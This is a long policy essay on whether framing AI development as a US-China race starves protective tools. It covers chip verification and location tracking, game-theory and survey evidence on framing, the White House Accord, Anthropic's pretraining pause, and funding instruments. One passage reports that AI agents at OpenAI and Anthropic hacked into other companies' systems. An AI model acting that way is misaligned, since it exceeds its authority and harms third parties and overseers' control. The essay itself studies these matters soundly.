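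Finding out what the chips compute is harder. Attestation helps somewhat, but it depends on trusting the chip's maker. Beijing has little reason to accept an American company's chip as evidence of American compliance, and Washington would feel the same about a Huawei chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a group of machines.

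A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a much longer piece of data, and any change to the data changes the number. Inspectors can hold the fingerprints while the developer keeps the data. Later they can ask for a sample and check that it matches, so the developer can't secretly change the records of what the machines did. Inspectors would still have to work out from those records whether the computing was allowed.

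Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If they handed over a fingerprint of each copy as they saved it, an inspector could later pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy and see whether the result matched the next. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has faked 5 per cent of them. An inspector who repeats 60 intervals has about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95^60) of missing every fake, and uses 0.6 per cent of the original run's computing.

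Inspecting a training run is difficult in practice. Chips of different types round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating. The inspector also needs access to the model and its training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Confirming that the declared run is genuine does not rule out a second, hidden one, so the inspector has to account for all the computing at a site. If the machines could have done 100 units of work in a month, and the declared run and ordinary customers used 70, the developer has to explain the other 30.

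People would still have to visit data centres to count chips and examine seals. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, but there is no AI treaty for inspectors to enforce. The audits under the White House Accord concern American companies' own safety practices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the hardware methods as "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice". The most mature are those that help enforce American export controls.

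### What export controls called into being

Smugglers evade American controls on chip exports to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as beyond dispute but its scale as unknown. Officials therefore want to know where chips go after they are sold. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

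In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location tracking a built-in feature of the most capable AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that these chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might include regular contact with a server to confirm their location. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip. The bill had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House by the time ASF and GeoComply published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which recommends confirming chips' locations with the kind of technology GeoComply sells. This is crowding in, because the rivalry between two governments has led a private company to hope it can sell a verification tool.

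Nvidia campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill reply that it explicitly forbids such features. But the clause they quote says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder the chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Either way, the bill is far more modest than Buterin's proposal for a chip that would stop running without weekly signatures.

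In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, remembers Nvidia's representatives telling him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. But in December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres.

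The bill drew more attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned. On 30 November, with Huang back in charge, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American auditors. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. It is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Three days after the announcement, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip bills that its members want in the year-end defence package, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

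Cost does not explain why location verification for AI chips took so long. The AI policy think tank IAPS estimated in its 2024 *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that the government could put in place in about a year. CSET thinks a full system would have a nontrivial but affordable cost. It recommends timed signals, followed by physical inspections when results are suspicious, and expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the system's serious shortcomings.

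Rivalry with China created the demand for location checks, but competition for foreign sales gave chip makers a reason to resist them. A buyer in Malaysia might prefer a chip that doesn't report its location to Washington. CSIS asks whether such controls would preserve the world's trust in American technology, and people who define winning as having everyone use American chips have reason to worry about losing that trust. CSET wants an independent organisation, certified by the Commerce Department, to run the verification servers to avoid conflicts of interest, whereas in Nvidia's programme the company that profits from the chip sales also supplies the tool.

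### Watching a rival and reassuring one

Seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could build most of Vela, its program for detecting nuclear tests, without Soviet permission. *Seismograph diplomacy* recounts how the Americans presented the worldwide seismograph network to host countries as a contribution to basic seismology, without disclosing its full surveillance purpose.

A satellite can find a large data centre and perhaps estimate its power use from its heat, but it can't tell a training run from a busy day of chatbot traffic, because computing doesn't send out waves that reveal what a machine is doing. A country that wants to know more needs spies, access to the building or some control over the chips. A chip exporter can impose controls on the chips it sells abroad without accepting any checks itself.

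Checks like these can make mutual verification harder. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A government that suspects American chips of sending information to Washington is unlikely to accept them as a neutral way to verify a treaty. The American system also does not cover chips that China makes for its own use, which any real agreement would have to include.

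The deeper problem is that a check can reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare, even though arms are expensive, because of a transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may learn which other missiles it does hold. If the only checks that would reassure one side expose the other to attack, both may prefer to keep arming.

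According to later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the trade-off is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and people use it throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI fits both descriptions, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Developing it would require the very largest data centres, which would distinguish the project from ordinary AI work, and nobody would yet depend on the result. States could keep military systems in other buildings, so inspectors would see little of them.

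The second part of their case is less convincing now than in 2024. The largest training runs produce commercial models that customers soon use in fields from software to medicine, so an early step towards superintelligence could look the same as work on an ordinary product. Katzke and Futerman also admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites or train with much less computing. Limits on research itself would probably be even harder to check, because a small experiment looks like any other program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines such limits, warns that work on verification could also show people how to evade them.

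Katzke and Futerman's other argument is about why states would want a treaty. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. In their example, a government gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one in nine.

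If the government expects racing alone to be worth 9, perhaps because it thinks it could control what it built and dominate afterwards, racing is worth 1 + 8p. Holding back then makes sense only if p, the probability that its rival also holds back, is above 50 per cent. If the government values racing alone at more than 10, it will race even when it is certain that the rival has stopped.

| Value of racing alone | How sure the government must be that its rival is holding back |
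|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11 per cent |
| 9 | More than 50 per cent |
| 9.9 | More than 91 per cent |
| Above 10 | No level of certainty is enough |

Verification makes a government surer of what its rival is doing, so it is most useful in the middle rows of the table. In a single round like this one, a government in the last row has no use for the treaty, so it has no reason to pay for tools that would make the treaty work. It might still pay to watch its rival, because it wants to know the size of its own lead. The single-race framing could therefore encourage tools for watching rivals and discourage tools for verifying treaties. Katzke and Futerman think governments should not be in the last row, because a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and concentrated power, which make winning alone worth much less than it appears. Actual governments also choose repeatedly, so even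 one tempted to cheat may hold back if it knows that inspectors would notice in time for its rival to respond.

### Could rivals build the tools together?

Joint research on verification may be safer than it sounds. Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of technical safety work that rivals could share and asked whether each would advance AI capabilities, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting AI incidents, than on infrastructure or evaluations.

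Their reason is that verification mostly confirms or refutes a claim somebody has already made. Working out what data a model learned from could reveal something valuable, but confirming that it learned from a dataset the developer has already named reveals much less. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

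Joint work on verification tools still carries risks. Designing checks into hardware may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips, and an inspector could learn about a data centre's security while counting its processors. A partner could also hide a weakness in the shared design and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They assess the risks of cooperation but do not compare them with the benefits, so their findings show that joint work is possible but not that either government wants it.

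The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for rivals developing treaty checks together. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how, between 1982 and 1990, they renegotiated the checks for two nuclear testing treaties that neither had ratified but both had observed since 1977. In 1988 each side brought its own instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. Van Der Vink and Paine also found that people had misused technical arguments for political ends, so better instruments did not settle the matter by themselves.

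### Which checks have a buyer

| Method | State in late 2026 | Who builds it | Who wants it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | In use on a small share of exported chips | Nvidia, location-software companies | Officials who enforce export controls |
| Attestation and sealed hardware | Attestation on sale, protection against physical tampering weaker | Chip makers, academic researchers | Cloud customers, for privacy and against theft |
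| Workload records | Research papers | Mostly academic and non-profit researchers | Researchers planning for a treaty |
| Re-running parts of training | Research papers | Mostly academic and non-profit researchers | Researchers planning for a treaty |
| Inspection | In use to check exported chips, untried for an AI treaty | Governments, Nvidia | Officials who enforce export controls |

The methods with paying customers help one side watch the other or protect a company's own secrets, while hardly anyone pays for methods that would let two governments check each other. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described methods for verifying the use of computing hardware as nascent, and no government appears to have started a program of Vela's size to develop them since.

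This pattern fits the critics' claim, but it doesn't show that the race took money away from mutual verification. Without a treaty under negotiation, a finance ministry could reasonably question the need for the tools. The critics would have a stronger case if officials had rejected a workable joint project, or refused to negotiate, because they wanted to win. The Cold War is a better test, because Washington funded seismology on a large scale once it was negotiating a test ban, even though the rivalry remained intense. If American and Chinese officials began serious talks on limiting AI and workload records still went unfunded, the lack of treaty talks would no longer be a good explanation.

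However, waiting for talks before funding the tools is risky. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that governments improve their methods of detecting nuclear programmes in bursts, usually after a crisis. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme and gained wider powers only after it was discovered in 1991. Meanwhile, commercial demand steadily improves general-purpose technologies that could also help someone build a bomb in secret. Allison and Herzog call the development of detectors "bespoke and underfunded".

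AI verification could follow the same course. Some of the work funded for export controls would also be useful to a treaty, since any agreement based on counting chips could start with a register of where they are. But the seismologists needed about a decade to reach the standard the negotiators wanted, and any check built into a chip would have to wait for a new chip design. If a crisis pushed Washington and Beijing into an agreement next year, they could probably locate many of the American-made chips but would have no tested way to prove to each other what those chips were doing.

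## Is it the framing or the competition itself that does the steering?

Nobody pays for tools that would let the US and China check each other's AI, and very few people pay for encrypted chatbots. Companies may neglect these tools only because few customers will pay for them, in which case they would neglect them even if nobody had ever called AI development a race.

The history of ordinary software fits this explanation. By 2001 Microsoft dominated the market for personal computers, and worms were spreading through its products, although no government was describing operating systems as a national race. In January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft then had thousands of Windows engineers stop new work for about two months to look for flaws. Commercial pressure had been enough to make Microsoft neglect security, and complaints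 from angry customers did a lot to change that.

People inside the AI companies also attribute the pressure to their rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blamed a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". But all these people have heard AI described as a race for years, so they can't know how they would behave if they hadn't.

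Competition could be the main influence on which safety technologies get built, and the framing could still have some effect, so the most useful tests keep the rivalry the same and change only the words used to describe it.

### Arguments about an arms race

The closest test involving AI is a survey experiment on 2,000 Americans, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

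- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

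Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both, and the articles changed their answers little. The exception was the article on the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer.

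This single result needs replication, because three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test would still be about one in four (1 − 0.95^6). It is also odd that the Hawking article, which gave the same warning about war, had no clear effect.

The control group had also read about an arms race, so the null results don't show that race framing is harmless. Zhang and Dafoe tested whether arguments for or against racing change people's minds once they have accepted that a race is under way. The nationalist article may have failed to change readers' views because they had already got most of its message from the opening sentence. Testing the framing would have required a group that read about the same Chinese and American spending without the words "arms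 race".

People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many respondents evidently saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. This is weak evidence against the idea that thinking about a race keeps people from considering anything else.

The same survey also asked some respondents whether "AI" should be carefully managed, and asked others the same question about "robots" or "AI and robots". The choice of term made no significant difference, according to *Appendix C* of the survey report. This is a small reason to doubt that renaming AI "super intelligence" will change many opinions, although "robots", unlike "super intelligence", doesn't suggest a finish line.

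### When only the name of the game changes

Psychologists have run a cleaner test of framing outside AI. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. They told some students it was the Wall Street Game and others it was the Community Game, but kept the payoffs identical. In the first round, about two-thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game, compared with about a third in the Wall Street Game.

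In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one of the two players had a choice to make, and when the second player could see the first player's move before choosing. The name therefore seems to have changed what players expected from each other more than what they wanted.

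If this carries over to AI, the single-race framing should have the most influence where developers and governments can't see what their rivals are doing. An American company can test a competitor's model on the day it is released, so the framing adds little to what it knows about that model. But it can't see how much computing power the competitor devotes to safety, and the US government knows even less about unreleased work in China. A company spending billions has much more reason to look past a label than students playing for small sums, though, so the framing probably affects real decisions less than it affects choices in these games.

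### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied behaviour in something closer to an AI race. They recruited people online and paired them as companies competing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. An Unsafe choice also immediately paid 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe choice paid 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round onwards, the game had a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round, so players couldn't plan for the end. Whoever had gone further when it stopped won 100 units.

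The drawback of Unsafe development was that the winner, but not the loser, might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback depended on the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different groups.

The incentives are easier to see in a game that lasts nine rounds, the theoretical average, with each player sticking to one choice throughout. The table shows one player's expected earnings.

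| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. When it is 60 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival. Safe earns 59 rather than 49 if the rival chooses Safe, and Unsafe earns 27 rather than 5 if the rival chooses Unsafe. The best choice therefore depends on what the player expects the rival to do. This is the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described between governments, and it means that a description of the rival could change behaviour without changing the payoffs.

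The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. A group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, seems to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, although the difference was fairly small. One figure caption reports the opposite, but the regression results and the discussion both fit the more natural reading that the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often.

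In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one of the simpler models, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The effect was much smaller, and just short of the usual standard of significance, in the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

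The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so a player who was behind was more likely to take the risk. This result barely reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more cautious when they were ahead.

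Fernández Domingos and Han point out that they kept the competition constant, and they gave every group the same description of it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people are less careful when they have a rival, or whether the word "race" makes them less careful than another word would. It also measures only corner-cutting, because players could not spend money on a protective tool.

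### What voters choose

If the public insisted on beating China whatever the risks, officials might have little choice but to neglect safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it the full 10. These ratings seem to show such public pressure, but people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership without being more worried than others about China leading. RAND took this as a sign that many Americans value leadership for the opportunities the technology offers.

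Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Of these, 43 per cent said American leadership was extremely or very important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, so the two results may differ mainly because the surveys offered different answer choices. Neither survey asked what people would give up for the US to lead.

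*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but more of them chose the rules than opposed them. The published summary gives no exact percentages for this choice, so it is hard to tell whether the majority was narrow or large. A Change Research survey a year earlier found majorities both for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's AI development.

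Change Research's question mentions China and the American lead, so its respondents had been given the race argument when they chose rules. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found similar views without asking people to make that choice, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In that poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development.

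Polls are weak evidence about funders and laboratories. Voters don't divide up research budgets, and they give up nothing by choosing stricter rules in a survey. A foundation officer may share the public's worries and still fund larger models because the board wants quick results. A poll taken in 2026 also can't show what Americans would think if they hadn't been hearing about the race with China since 2017. The surveys do suggest that public opinion doesn't force officials to put winning first. When officials do so, their own beliefs or industry pressure are better explanations. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump, a donation that could influence policy regardless of how anyone described AI development.

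The Pew survey also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, although the leading models are American. Players in the paired game saw exactly how far ahead or behind they were, but officials get much of their information about who is ahead from speeches and news reports. If people who feel they are losing take more risks, as the paired game weakly suggests, a false belief that they are behind could have the same effect as actually falling behind.

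### The Accord and the limits of self-policing

Company conduct in 2026 gives better evidence about how much choice competition leaves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

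1. Each company monitors what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

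The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

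Six fierce competitors accepted outside audits on the day the president ordered the government to start saying "super intelligence", so neither the rivalry nor the language prevented the agreement. But the signatories did not agree to slow down, hold back a model or limit their computing power, and Gan's model predicts that the Accord won't slow anyone. Companies seem able to accept protective measures that cost money when their main rivals accept them too. Measures that delay their work are harder to accept.

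Outside events also pushed the companies to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, and congressional elections were five weeks away. On the same day, Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Competition probably helps explain why executives ignored the warnings, but managers in many industries ignore warnings when a product is selling well.

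### A six-week delay

Amodei announced a more demanding step at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and powers to slow the frontier. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

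Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same essay, he describes pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he accepts much of the race framing and his company's rivals are close behind, yet the company still put protective work ahead of its schedule, which would be hard to explain if competition dictated everything.

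Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's training delay. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and Reuters reported that its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or may have thought the delay trivial. Sam Altman seems more worried about shareholders. In September he said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

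The 42-day pause in pretraining may have had little effect on the pace of development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so it loses far less than 42 days of progress. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't currently check this, which is a reason to want verification tools.

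Lifland is more impressed by Anthropic's other experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping this policy throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but adopted only 14 when acting alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a willing company.

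The small effect of the training delay could mean that a company under competitive pressure makes only gestures that sacrifice little. It could also mean that protective work slows progress less than race talk implies, if six weeks of better security and alignment really set progress back by two or three days. The second reading would weaken the claim that competition leaves companies no choice, and habit, profit and beliefs about the race would then explain more of the neglect. But the estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, and does not cover the sales Anthropic might lose by releasing a model six weeks late.

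Amodei also describes competition that favours protection. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He is not a neutral source on his own company's influence, but the effect is plausible wherever skilled people are scarce and care about safety.

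Lifland and Amodei both want AI to slow down and think the American lead over China is short, but they disagree about a pause. Amodei opposes one because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened. Their disagreement is largely about what China wants, and descriptions may matter most on this question, where the race story and Chinese policy documents differ. However, Lifland has no shareholders to satisfy, so his conclusion may reflect his position as well as his view of China.

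### An experiment that would separate them

A convincing study would vary the competition and its description separately. Suppose a public funder gave 200 research teams equal budgets and let each decide how to divide its budget between capability and protective tools. The funder would promise half the teams to renew every good project, and tell the other half that it would renew only the better project in each pair. Within each half, some teams would read that their field was a race to AGI that one country would win, while others would read the same facts about the same foreign competitors without the description of a race. The numbers below are invented to show what the results might look like.

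| Protective share of budget | Neutral description | Race description |
|---|---|---|
| Every good project renewed | 30% | 28% |
| Only the better project renewed | 18% | 12% |

Here competition alone lowers the protective share by 12 points, from 30 to 18. The race description lowers it by 2 points where teams aren't competing and by 6 where they are. A result like this would mean that competition has a larger effect than the framing, and that the framing makes that effect worse. If the two columns were the same, the critics would have to drop the claim that the wording matters, at least for research teams of this kind.

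Grant reviewers would be easier to study, because funders already make many decisions on paper. A funder could randomly give reviewers one of two introductions to the same call for proposals, then compare the share of approved projects that were protective. If reviewers normally give 30 per cent of their approvals to protective projects, the experiment would need about 1,250 independent approvals in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 25 per cent. Detecting a fall to 20 per cent would take only about 300. Decisions by the same reviewer aren't independent, so the experiment would need more approvals than these estimates.

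A laboratory could run a similar test on hiring. It could advertise the same jobs with two descriptions of its mission, one about reaching AGI first and one about making AI that people can trust, and count the security and privacy engineers who apply. This would show whether race language drives away the people who build protective tools, but not whether managers would give them any computing power once hired.

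Where randomising isn't possible, researchers could match funders that had similar budgets and similar protective shares, then compare them before and after an event that exposed only some of them to race language. If the exposed funders' protective share fell from 12 to 9 per cent while the others' fell from 12 to 11, the estimated effect would be a two-point drop. The event has to change the talk without changing the rivalry. The release of a strong Chinese model would be a poor choice, because it would expose all funders to both more race language and a stronger competitor. September's order on "super intelligence" is better. But funders outside the government read the same news as federal agencies, so the comparison would probably underestimate the effect.

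None of these designs works well for the companies at the frontier, which are too few to compare statistically and whose decisions depend on one another. To study them, researchers would need to know what reasons managers gave for refusing staff or computing power to protective projects. If managers cited lost sales, that would support the commercial explanation. But if they refused a project that customers were willing to pay for and cited the need to reach AGI before a rival, the decision would be much harder to explain without the race framing.

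## What could move effort towards protective tools while the competition continues?

A funder who wants more protective tools doesn't need to know whether race talk or ordinary competition caused the shortage, since a grant for verification research pays for the same work either way. The cause matters more to people who want to change how others describe AI, because a new description can help only if the current one contributed to the shortage.

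Governments and philanthropists can use at least six instruments, which differ in who bears the loss if no useful tool comes of them.

| Instrument | How it works | Who loses if no useful tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted grant | A funder picks a subject and pays researchers in advance | The funder |
| Prize | A funder pays whoever meets a published goal | The competitors |
| Advance purchase commitment | A funder promises to buy a product, or top up its price, before companies invest in making it | Mostly the developers |
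| Procurement | A government makes protection a condition of its own purchases | Suppliers, or the government if it pays for development |
| Liability | Courts make companies pay for harm they cause | Companies and their insurers |
| Safety standard | A rule obliges every company in a market to use protection | Companies and their customers |

### Paying researchers to change subject

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. Sometimes it sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the one the NIH had chosen.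 Both effects faded after four or five years.

Myers also estimated what it costs to move a scientist to a new subject, by comparing who entered each competition with the money on offer and how close its subject was to their earlier work. To change subject by 30 per cent, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million, more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. Closeness to earlier work matters much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work is closest to a subject had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. But Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

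For protective AI tools, this suggests paying people who already work on related subjects. A cryptographer or a chip-security engineer would probably cost less to recruit to verification research than someone who trains language models. The $4 million figure comes from biomedicine, though, where changing subject can mean new equipment and years of retraining. AI researchers may move more easily, although the salaries they can earn elsewhere raise the cost.

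Some of the money will also produce results outside its intended area. Lecture slides published by the NBER, an American network of economists, report that each extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more industry patents, half of them for diseases other than the intended one. If AI research spreads in the same way, some spending on security will improve capability, and vice versa.

### Prizes and promised purchases

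A prize sets up a race deliberately, but there is surprisingly little evidence that prizes work. Rethink Priorities' *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* found only one study that showed a causal effect of innovation prizes on patents, and it covered England in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The report's best guess is that a large prize attracts two to ten times its value in private money. Prizes seem to suit problems with a clear goal but no clear way to reach it. Challenge Works, which runs prizes, describes them in *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) as a complement to other policies and warns that badly designed ones can do harm.

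DARPA's contest for automatic patching had a clear goal, because a system either repaired a planted flaw or didn't. But few operators of critical infrastructure adopted the winning tools. Unlike a prize, which pays for the invention, an advance purchase commitment pays when people use the tool.

The best-known commitment of this kind paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. A vaccine maker has to build its factory before it negotiates prices for poor countries. Buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of production, so a company that expects this builds too little or nothing. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain that a promise made before the company invests can solve this problem.

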